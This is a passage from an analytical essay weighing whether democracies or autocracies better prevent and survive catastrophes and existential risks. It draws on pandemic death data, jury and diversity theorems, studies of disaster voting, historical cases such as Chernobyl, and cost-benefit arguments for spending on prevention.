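COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months. By official death counts, many autocracies did better than the United States and much of Europe. But those counts include only the deaths that doctors attributed to the virus and that the government was willing to publish, which makes countries harder to compare.

Excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes in a period minus the number expected from earlier years, are a better measure than reported deaths. If an official relabels a COVID-19 death as pneumonia, it still counts toward the total. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy have the same population. In the democracy, 20,000 people die and the government reports 18,000 of them. In the autocracy, 30,000 die and the government reports 10,000. The autocracy's reported deaths are 44% lower than the democracy's, although its actual deaths are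 50% higher.

Some real gaps were about this large. Russia's excess deaths were roughly three times its official COVID-19 count. China's strict controls kept deaths very low for almost three years, until the government abandoned them in December 2022. Many outside estimates put deaths in the following weeks at more than a million, while the government acknowledged fewer than 100,000. China's record therefore looked far better in 2021 than in 2023, so a comparison depends on its date as well as on the measure used.

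Switching to excess deaths removes much of the autocracies' apparent advantage, but it doesn't prove that democracies did better. India, an electoral democracy, also reported only a small fraction of its likely deaths, partly because many people there die without a doctor recording the cause. Some of the poorest autocracies register so few deaths that researchers must estimate the excess with a model. Rich democracies also have older populations, which were more vulnerable to the virus whatever the government did.

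Democracies differed enormously from one another. New Zealand had almost no excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic, while the United States had a great many. Trust may explain part of this, since people who trust their government and each other are more likely to follow its advice and accept a vaccine. Vesco and colleagues suggest that competent administration builds trust and compliance, so trust and state capacity may not be fully separate explanations. Porter and Gibbons treat the democracies' poor response as an example of the harm ignorant voters can do, but add that most existing non-democracies would also have been terribly underprepared for a much deadlier virus.

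### Inequality and collapse

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that more equal societies are more likely to survive a crisis, and that democracy makes them more durable. Kemp uses the name "Goliaths" for the big, hierarchical societies that have dominated recorded history. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, a report on a talk he gave there, describes how he thinks they collapse. In his account, wealth becomes concentrated and turns into political power. The people at the top use that power to extract more and more from everyone else, by violence or the threat of it, until the society is so "hollowed out" that it falls apart.

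Research on disasters supports part of this mechanism. Quiroz Flores and Smith cite work by the economists Nejat Anbarci, Monica Escaleras and Charles Register, who see inequality as an obstacle to the collective action that produces building codes and safer construction. If the rich can protect themselves privately, they have little reason to pay for everyone else's safety. An unequal society may then enter a crisis with weaker defences than it could afford.

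The historical argument covers some 300,000 years and depends heavily on which societies one counts. Kemp says Goliaths share entrenched inequality before they collapse. But nearly every large state before modern times was very unequal, including the ones that lasted. If nine in ten collapsed states were unequal, and so were nine in ten survivors, inequality would not help us predict which states collapse. Supporting the claim requires comparing collapse rates among more and less equal societies of similar size and surroundings.

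Individual cases can point either way. Kemp's example of a society that restrained its elite is ancient Athens, which filled many public offices by lottery. Athenian democracy lasted a little under two centuries, with interruptions, and excluded women and slaves throughout. The Roman Empire was much more unequal and lasted far longer. Kemp could fairly reply that Athenian democracy ended because Macedon conquered Athens, not because it failed from within. But many Goliaths fell to invaders too, and it's often hard to say whether an invasion would have succeeded against a healthier society.

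It is also uncertain whether inequality causes collapse. Elites in a long-lived state have centuries to accumulate land and offices, so inequality may be high before a collapse simply because the state is old. A drought or a long war can both make the rich more grasping and bring down the state. Kemp's account could still be right in many of these cases, but the order of events alone doesn't establish it.

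Collapse can mean that a dynasty ends while its tax offices keep working, or that an empire breaks into smaller states while most villagers go on farming. Historians still dispute how far the western Roman Empire collapsed and how far it turned into something else. The end of a state could even improve life for peasants who had been paying heavy taxes. None of these outcomes is close to extinction, and people always built new states afterwards.

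Kemp's argument bears on existential risk mainly through the claim that a modern collapse would not stay local, as earlier ones did. Today a breakdown could spread through trade and finance, and some of the states that might break down have nuclear weapons. If inequality makes such states more fragile, reducing it could make a worldwide collapse less likely. But this extrapolates from old empires to nuclear-armed states, and the evidence that inequality made those empires fragile is already uncertain.

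### When there is no second election

Voters could punish a government for an accident, though not for one that caused human extinction. If a leak from a laboratory killed a few thousand people, voters could remove the government that had neglected safety there, and its successor would have a reason to prevent a larger leak. This helps only if a smaller, survivable accident happens before one that would cause extinction.

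The earthquake studies suggest that past disasters strongly affect how well a country prepares. Plümper and Neumayer expect the same earthquake to do far more damage in Spain than in Japan. Both are rich democracies, but strong earthquakes are rare in Spain, while Japan has suffered so many that it prepared for them. Ahlbom and Povitkina describe a similar process in Turkey, where newspapers attacked the government's incompetence after a series of disasters in the 1990s, and the response to an earthquake in 2003 was more efficient. No country has experienced an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter, so none has had this reason to prepare for one.

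A free press may be more useful than elections for reducing existential risk, because journalists can expose a danger before anyone has died. The Chinese government itself caused the Great Leap Forward famine, which continued for years because people who knew the truth were afraid to say it. A reckless weapons programme or a concealed laboratory accident is more like that famine than like an earthquake. Freedom to publish bad news should make such dangers easier to stop, provided that journalists can find out about them and readers can understand them.

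There is also some evidence about unusually large disasters. In Quiroz Flores and Smith's data, disasters kill 10,000 people in about 1% of cases overall but in only 0.21% of cases in democracies. This comparison doesn't adjust for wealth. Vesco and colleagues do, and find that political conditions have modest effects on a typical flood but matter more for the worst ones. Even so, the deadliest disasters in these datasets killed a tiny fraction of humanity, and we don't know whether the pattern continues at a scale thousands of times larger.

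The findings apply more directly to a global catastrophe that leaves most people alive. After a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, the number of further deaths would depend on whether governments shared out food, kept order and told the truth about shortages. Societies that managed this would be less likely to collapse beyond recovery. Sen's mechanism could still work if newspapers and elections survived, but it would mostly protect a government's own citizens. Voters short of food might well demand a ban on grain exports, even if people abroad starved as a result.

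## Whether many voters judge risks better than a few rulers or experts

Voters need no expertise to notice that people are starving, but they would need a good deal to judge whether a laboratory's safety rules are strict enough or whether a new technology could kill everyone. Most voters know little about such questions. But a large group can sometimes be right much more often than its individual members, and rulers and experts make mistakes too.

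### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting majorities comes from the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a group has to choose between two options, and one of them is objectively better. Each voter has the same probability p of picking the better option, and the voters' chances of being right are independent of one another. If the number of voters n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

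P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, and each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

When each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote is more reliable in a larger group. If each voter is right 52% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 55% of the time, a majority of 101 about 66%, and a majority of 1,001 about 90%. But larger groups also magnify a slight tendency to be wrong. If each voter is right only 48% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is right about 10% of the time, much less often than a single voter.

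If millions of voters were each right 52% of the time, their majority would almost certainly be right, but at 48% it would almost certainly be wrong. Nobody can measure voters' accuracy that precisely, least of all on a question such as whether an experiment with a pathogen is safe. Comparisons with experts are just as sensitive to small differences in voters' accuracy. If fifteen independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 95% of the time. That is better than the majority of 1,001 voters with 52% accuracy, but worse than the majority of 1,001 voters with 53% accuracy, which is right about 97% of the time.

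Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give one reason to doubt that people are systematically worse than chance. Anyone who knew this about themselves could improve by reversing all their judgements. But people can discover it only if they learn afterwards which answers were right, and although they get plenty of such feedback about the weather, they get none about extinction.

The theorem also counts every mistake as equally serious. If one in a hundred warnings of disaster is true, a public that dismisses them all will be right 99% of the time but wrong about the one real disaster. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a related problem, based on an objection by the philosopher David Estlund. People often fail to recognise a correct answer if it seemed very unlikely beforehand, as most existential risks do.

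### What voters know

Porter and Gibbons, who are sceptical of democracy, doubt that most voters do better than chance on many important issues, including existential risk. They start from the economist Anthony Downs's theory of rational ignorance. Learning about policy takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election. If a better government would be worth $10,000 to a voter who has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, voting for the right side is worth a tenth of a cent to that voter, too little to justify even a minute's reading.

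This counts only the voter's own gain. If the better government would also reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, the same vote would save 0.8 lives in expectation. An altruistic voter would therefore have good reason to study the subject, provided that doing so could reveal which side was better.

In practice, most people don't seem to study much. According to Porter and Gibbons, decades of research show that typical voters don't know basic facts about how political institutions work, who the candidates are and what they propose. Surveys in the United States, for instance, have repeatedly found that people think foreign aid takes up many times its real share of the federal budget. Most voters know even less about the technical subjects behind existential risks.

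These surveys measure knowledge rather than the quality of people's votes. Someone who can't name the health minister may still vote sensibly on pandemics by following a party, a newspaper or a medical association they trust. Porter and Gibbons reply that voters also neglect to find out which sources are reliable, because doing so takes effort, and that parties often pander to voters' misconceptions.

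Voters' ignorance would do little harm if their errors were random. Suppose 10% of voters know the right answer and the other 90% toss a coin. On average, 55% of votes will be correct, and in a large electorate the informed 10% will nearly always decide the result. But if the uninformed voters are slightly biased toward the wrong answer and only 44% of them choose correctly, the share of correct votes falls to 49.6% and the majority is wrong.

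The economist Bryan Caplan's theory of rational irrationality gives a reason to expect voters' errors to lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. A voter loses almost nothing by holding a mistaken political belief, unlike a buyer who misjudges a used car and has to pay for the repairs. Voters can therefore keep beliefs that are comforting or that their friends share, and in some circles they could lose those friends by changing their minds. Špecián, in *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, adds that people find information more credible when it confirms what they already think, and that some vote to show loyalty to their group.

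Porter and Gibbons cite Caplan's evidence that the public is systematically mistaken about economics. There is no comparable evidence about existential risk, where it would be hard even to decide which answers are correct. Their argument shows that we can't assume voters are more than 50% accurate, which is enough to undermine a simple appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, but it doesn't show that voters are less than 50% accurate.

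### Mistakes that people share

Condorcet's other condition, independence, fails even if voters never speak to each other, because they rely on much of the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a trial in which an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. Most jurors will convict, and enlarging the jury from twelve to a thousand would not prevent the mistake.

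They therefore replace Condorcet's conditions with more realistic ones. Voters may do worse than chance on some problems, as long as problems that each voter has a 60% chance of getting right, for example, are at least as common as problems that each has a 40% chance of getting right. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%. Suppose that each voter has a 60% chance of being right on seven problems in ten, and a 40% chance on the other three, where the evidence is misleading. A majority of 1,001 voters will almost always be right on the seven and wrong on the three, so it will be right about 70% of the time, and a majority of a million voters would be no more reliable.

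Voters can also copy each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter has some chance of following an opinion leader instead of using their own judgement. If the leader and the voters' own judgements are each right 52% of the time, and each voter has a 10% chance of following the leader, the chance that a majority of 1,001 voters is right falls from 90% to about 53%. This happens because the 100 or so followers are enough to make the majority almost always agree with the leader.

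The same reasoning applies to experts, who attend the same conferences and read the same papers. If the fifteen experts in the earlier example always agreed, they would be right 70% of the time rather than 95%. Cremer and Kemp object that researchers on existential risk rely on an uncommon set of moral views, and also note how much of the field's money came from a few technology fortunes. By December 2021, one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given about $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. These researchers may well know more than the public about particular hazards, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately.

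But adding voters doesn't always help. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that if each new voter is sufficiently less competent than the last, a group can become less reliable as it grows, until it is no better than a coin toss. In theory, the most accurate rule gives more weight to more competent voters. That would favour some form of epistocracy (more power for the more knowledgeable), but there may be no way to measure how well people judge dangers that have never occurred.

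### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

Another argument for including many people doesn't depend on counting votes. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated teams of simple computer programs searching for the best solution to a problem. They arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each program had a search rule made of three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the solutions that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to an improvement. The next member then started from that point, and the team stopped only when no member could find a higher value.

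Teams of ten programs picked at random did better than teams of the ten best individual programs. When the programs could look up to 12 places ahead, the random teams reached an average value of 94.5 and the teams of the best programs 92.6. When they could look up to 20 places ahead, the averages were 96.1 and 93.5. The best programs had similar rules and tended to get stuck in the same places, while a random team usually had a member who could find a way forward. But the programs differed little in individual ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3, so teams picked at random had members almost as able as the best.

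Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions, a random team drawn from a large enough pool of problem-solvers will outperform a team of the same size made up of the best individuals. They assume that no problem-solver ever makes a solution worse, that none can always find the best solution, that somebody can improve on any solution except the best, and that one problem-solver is better than all the others.

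The political theorist Landemore uses this result to defend democracy. Nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face, so nobody can pick the right experts for all of them. She argues that including everyone on equal terms brings in the widest range of ways of thinking. Where the theorem's conditions hold, she says, a random group of people who think differently will do better than "a bunch of Einsteins".

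Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value. It also relies on unlimited copies of each problem-solver, and a team of copies performs no better than one copy alone. Thompson illustrates this with six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce all six at least once. Ten thousand throws will produce more than fifty copies of the best one, so the "best fifty" are all identical. The theorem therefore compares a team that contains everybody, including the best individual, with the best individual alone.

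Thompson also repeated the simulation and found that the most diverse possible teams did worse than a typical random team. On this view, randomness explains the result better than diversity does. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replies that Thompson's mathematical objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds the point about randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argues that diversity does explain the result and calls for clearer ways of measuring it.

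These replies don't justify the step from the theorem to democracy. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that Landemore's Einsteins are identical by assumption. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which a group chosen for ability beats a more diverse one, which shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, re-examined the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that we can't reliably use these models to predict when.

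The most useful test for existential risk concerns expertise. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues found that a program's success on one half of the circle of solutions explained only 1% of the variation in its success on the other half, so the "best" programs were mostly lucky. When the researchers gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that some programs had a skill that carried over, teams of the best programs usually won. Changing other settings, such as how the team worked together, could give random teams the advantage again.

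Existential risks fall somewhere between these cases. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting extinctions, which is a reason to consult people with varied outlooks. But virologists have tested knowledge of viruses, and a random group of citizens would be foolish to ignore it. Every program in these models can also check immediately whether a new solution is better than the old one, whereas people often can't tell which of two safety plans for a pathogen laboratory is better. Even if diversity is valuable, an unelected panel of historians, engineers and virologists from several countries could be quite diverse.

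### One hypothesis or several

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio 2023), an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio makes a related argument that depends less on how clever the participants are. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that acts on only one interpretation of the evidence, and a democracy to a Bayesian reasoner who gives weight to every plausible interpretation.

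The difference matters most when an unlikely hypothesis would be disastrous if true. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being the kind that ends in disaster half the time. The overall risk of disaster is 5%. If success has a value of 1 and disaster a value of −100, the project is a very bad gamble. A dictator who acts only on the most likely hypothesis will treat the risk as zero and go ahead.

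But a majority vote can fail in the same way. If nine in ten voters believe the project is harmless, and everyone votes according to the hypothesis they find most likely, the project will win. Bengio's comparison fits the debate before a vote, and rules that let a worried minority delay a project or demand evidence, better than it fits the vote itself. A dictator could also weigh several hypotheses, but advisers may be reluctant to mention the ones the dictator dislikes. The argument is an analogy, and Bengio offers no data on how often either kind of government reasons this way.

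Elections are an especially poor way to weigh hypotheses about existential risk because, as Porter and Gibbons note, most elections offer voters no option that addresses it. Voters choose between candidates who each have policies on taxes, health care and much else. If two candidates would regulate dangerous research in the same way, the result will not affect that research, however well informed the voters are. This limits both the good that wise voters can do and the harm that ignorant ones can do, since officials and legislators make most of these decisions between elections.

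### Voting out a government that fails

Democracy may not need voters who can recognise good policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib, who defend democracy for the far future, draw on the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Popper valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Przeworski emphasises that losers accept an election because they expect another chance to win. On this view, voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out.

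Goldstein and Salib think the argument from error correction is more durable than Condorcet's. They expect future technology to make individual forecasts so accurate that pooling voters' opinions adds little. But they expect error correction to matter more as the range of possible futures widens and bad rulers can entrench themselves more easily.

The argument is strong for visible, gradual harms that a new policy can reverse. London's smog killed thousands of people in December 1952. The government was slow to respond, but under public pressure Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956. Most Londoners didn't need to understand the chemistry of coal smoke to demand action. Even in cases like this, voters have to connect the harm to the right cause, and they may punish a government for something it couldn't control.

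Voters can't correct a mistake after extinction, so they would have to learn from near-misses. How much these help depends on how common they are. Suppose near-misses and catastrophes both occur at random, with an average of nine near-misses for every catastrophe. The chance that a near-miss comes first is then 9/10. If the public hears about only a third of the near-misses and acts on those, the chance that it acts in time falls to 3/4. If it acts on only one in nine, the chance is 1/2. Some dangers may give no warning, because the first serious failure would cause extinction.

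Voters can also misread a near-miss, because an accident that almost happened can look like proof that the safety systems work. They may need experts to tell them how close it came, so their limited knowledge is still a problem. It is a smaller one, though, because it is easier to understand that a dangerous germ escaped last year than to estimate the probability that one will escape.

Governments can hide near-misses too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Soviet citizens could not have voted the government out, and they had no chance to learn that it was running a biological weapons programme near their homes.

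### How bad news fails to reach a dictator

Secrecy can mislead rulers as well as the public. In a dictatorship, an official who reports a failure may lose a job or worse, so officials at each level have a reason to soften bad news before passing it up, as local officials did during China's Great Leap Forward. If a report must pass through five officials, and each relays it honestly 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 33% of the time. Two more independent routes, each equally reliable, such as a free press and an opposition party, would raise the chance to about 70%. Dictators know that their subordinates lie, and many employ inspectors and secret police to check on them, but these people also depend on the dictator's favour.

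In the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, important information repeatedly failed to reach the people who needed it. Tests at another Soviet nuclear plant in 1983 had revealed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power instead. The operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous this was. After the explosion, the plant's managers sent Moscow radiation readings that were far too low, partly because their instruments could not measure higher levels. Officials did not evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat until the afternoon of the next day. The government told the public nothing for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

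Democracies have hierarchies too. Three months before Chernobyl, the American space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned the night before that cold weather could damage the seals. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who gave final approval for the launch were never told about the dispute. A presidential commission held public hearings and published the causes within five months. The Soviet government's report that August put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators, and a fuller official account of the reactor's design flaws did not appear until the early 1990s. But even after the public American inquiry, NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and investigators again found that engineers' concerns had not reached the people in charge.

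## Elections and the neglect of distant dangers

Most protection against distant dangers costs money now and brings benefits later, as building codes do, so governments are tempted to neglect it. Porter and Gibbons think this short-termism may be democracy's most important weakness in dealing with existential risk.

### How elections shorten horizons

Suppose a flood wall takes five years to build and then prevents $10 million of damage a year for fifty years. A president with a four-year term has to raise the money but will see none of the benefit before the next election. John and MacAskill report in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead. Official estimates of what a law will cost rarely cover more than a decade, so a government can make a policy look cheaper by pushing its costs beyond that point.

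The incentive is weaker still for rare disasters. If a deadly pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year, a government that does nothing has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without one. Halving the risk would raise that to 98%. Voters would almost always see no pandemic whether or not the government had prepared, and if it had, they would notice only the taxes that paid for the preparation.

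Politicians also depend on companies and donors, who may press for policies with quick benefits. Long-term promises are hard to believe because the next government can cancel a programme and spend the money on something else. Voters who expect this have a reason to oppose the programme even if they care a lot about the future.

People who are not yet born can't vote, donate or protest, but they have no say in a dictatorship either. Several other causes of short-sightedness that John and MacAskill list, such as procrastination and a tendency to react more to vivid dangers than to statistics, also affect unelected rulers. Even if democracies are short-sighted, elections may not be the main reason.

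### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. To test whether the president's party did better in a county when the county had received more of either kind of spending in the previous three years, they compared each county with itself at other elections and adjusted for national swings.

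Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, and the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Preparedness was nevertheless an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in the next four-year election cycle. They put the total savings at about $15, assuming that the protection then wears out by 6% a year and discounting later savings by 4% a year. The $7.37 estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, so the next dollar would probably save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and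 only $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters remember only what happened just before the election, although the word "myopic" in the title suggests this. The effect of relief was about the same whether they counted the last year's spending or all three years'. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. They may therefore have been rewarding private goods rather than ignoring the future. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention that benefited them personally. The finding about individual payments also counts against selectorate theory, which predicts that leaders with large coalitions will win support through public goods.

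Many people tell researchers that they want prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found more public interest in preparedness than legislators tend to assume. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a survey in which respondents gave 48% of disaster spending to preparedness, far more than the country does now. Most respondents favoured prevention even when it involved trade-offs, regardless of party or trust in the government.

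These surveys are compatible with the election results, because someone can favour flood defences without knowing which politician paid for them. Voters can also judge a relief cheque more easily than they can tell a useful flood wall from a wasteful contract. If voters want prevention but don't notice it, governments might win votes by making it more visible.

Some evidence supports this. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under a well-publicised programme called Project Impact. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better between 1996 and 2000 in counties that received grants than in others, though Healy and Malhotra warn that the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the programme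 with limiting the damage.

A disaster elsewhere can also make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won easily even in Los Angeles, which would gain little from most of the spending. But interest can fade before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina arrived.

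### Do autocrats look further ahead?

Some people who worry about catastrophes have concluded that elections get in the way of preventing them. The astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), wrote that only "an enlightened despot" could push through the measures needed to navigate this century safely.

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson explained why even a selfish despot might plan ahead. He compared a roving bandit, who steals everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who controls one territory and taxes the same people every year. The stationary bandit does better by leaving people enough to invest, and by paying for order and roads, because he will take a share of whatever they produce later. A secure autocrat has the same incentives, but one who expects a coup next year has every reason to behave like a roving bandit.

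A secure ruler is much more likely to still be in power to benefit from a long-term project. If a project pays off in twenty years, a ruler with a 2% risk of losing power each year has a 67% chance of lasting that long, while a ruler with a 15% yearly risk has only a 4% chance.

Olson and three colleagues reported in 1996 that property rights were more secure under autocrats who had already ruled for a long time, and in older democracies than in newer ones. This fits the theory, although autocrats may also survive longer because they respect property. But Melnick and colleagues found that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in office, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that security makes rulers generous. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for more than thirty years while its roads fell apart. Autocrats may even see long-term investments such as roads as a threat, because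 rebels can use them too.

Few autocrats can be confident of staying in power for decades, and many risk prison or death if they fall. A defeated president can usually leave office safely, and the president's party still has to face voters in later elections. Parties may also lead autocracies to plan further ahead, which would fit Keefer and colleagues' finding that autocracies with well-institutionalized parties prepared better for earthquakes. But even Olson's most secure ruler has no selfish reason to care about dangers that will arrive after his death, unless he expects his children to inherit the country.

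### Comparing countries' records

Climate change is a good test of these ideas because the costs of acting come long before the benefits. Barrett and Schmidt note that even people who favour more authoritarian responses to it often concede that existing authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. In 2009 the political scientists Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer found that democracies made stronger political commitments on climate change than other countries, but that democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous. Voters and campaigners may find it easier to get governments to sign agreements than to raise the price of fuel.

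Krznaric's correlation between democracy and concern for future generations comes from a broader measure, the Intergenerational Solidarity Index. Its creator, the scientist Jamie McQuilkin, first published it in *Doing Justice to the Future* (2018) and later revised it with Krznaric. As Roman Krznaric's *About the Index* explains, it scores countries from 1 to 100 on three groups of indicators:

- **Environmental:** change in forest cover, carbon footprint relative to national income, and the share of energy from renewable and nuclear sources.
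- **Economic:** inequality of wealth, the current account balance, and net savings.
- **Social:** pupils per primary teacher, child mortality compared with what national income would predict, and the birth rate.

The index takes the ordinary average within each group and then the geometric mean of the three group scores, so high scores in two groups do little to offset a very low score in the third. For example, a country with group scores of 90, 90 and 10 gets 43, while the ordinary average would be 63. A tenth indicator then reduces the scores of countries that produce a lot of fossil fuel.

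openDemocracy's *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*, an article by Krznaric, reports the results for 122 countries. The 60 democracies had an average score of 60 and the 62 autocracies an average of 42. Democracies took 21 of the top 25 places, and autocracies took 21 of the bottom 25. China came 25th and Singapore 41st, although admirers of their long-term planning often hold them up as models. The United States came 62nd.

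The two groups overlap a lot. A quarter of the democracies fell in the lower half of the scale, while 37% of the autocracies reached the upper half. Roman Krznaric's *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* adds that high-scoring autocracies such as China and Vietnam are much more decentralised than low-scoring ones such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia. This could mean that spreading power within an autocracy helps, but a handful of countries is too few to establish it.

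The index is a weak measure of foresight. Iceland scores well partly because it has plenty of hydroelectric and geothermal energy, which no government planned. Small primary classes and low child mortality benefit people who are alive now, so a government could achieve them without thinking far ahead. The index gives its top score for birth rates to 1.8 children per woman, which reflects its makers' view of how fast populations should shrink. They considered including the discount rate that governments apply to public spending, which would measure concern for the future more directly, but too few countries had data.

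The comparison with democracy also can't separate the effect of elections from the effects of independent courts and civil liberties, because its measure of liberal democracy includes all three. McQuilkin and Krznaric admit that a country can score well by benefiting its own future citizens at other countries' expense. None of the ten indicators covers nuclear weapons, laboratory safety or AI. The index is decent evidence that autocracies don't generally plan further ahead than democracies, but very weak evidence of how either kind of government handles existential risk.

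### What voters would gain from prevention

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that people alive today would gain more than they paid from much of the spending needed. For that spending, they therefore reject the usual complaint about short-termism, which assumes that present voters would have to make sacrifices for future people.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if spread evenly. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

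Shulman and Thornley propose precautions for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To value this reduction, they use the US government's standard method for judging safety rules, which starts from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At each step they choose a figure that makes the programme look less worthwhile.

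| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| American lives saved, on average, by a 0.1-point cut in risk | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life, the lowest official figure | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting by 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value that goes to Americans alive today | $517 billion |
| Cost of the programme | under $400 billion |

The benefits are over 20 times the costs with the government's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in risk, which they consider more realistic.

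The weakest step is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the total risk is 1.85% a decade, that is only a thirtieth of it. But if Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the programme would have to remove a third of the risk, which is much harder to believe.

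Their case for spending on pandemics is stronger because it doesn't depend on unprecedented events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so this would prevent one in five of them.

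Shulman and Thornley argue that these dangers are neglected because people find such catastrophes hard to imagine, and because anyone who campaigns for prevention bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians therefore hear few demands for prevention. If this explanation is right, the neglect is not mainly a conflict between generations, and even an entirely selfish electorate could vote for much more protection than it has now if somebody made the danger clear.

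Cost-benefit analysis of this kind still would not justify building refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, because they would save few of the people alive today. It also would not justify very expensive measures, such as paying researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies. Shulman and Thornley suggest letting people pay for refuges out of concern for the future. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

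They expect the remaining gap to be small, because precautions overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Halving either chance lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but then halving the other lowers it only to 0.25%, which is half as large a reduction. The example is sound, though nobody knows how closely real precautions resemble it.

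A method that counts only deaths gives no value to preventing a permanent tyranny that keeps its subjects alive, a larger omission that Shulman and Thornley don't discuss. It also treats extinction as less than twice as bad as a disaster that kills five billion of nine billion people, although humanity could recover from that disaster. Present voters motivated by fear of death would therefore fund a lot of protection against existential risk, but would not direct the money to the worst outcomes.

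### Institutions for future generations

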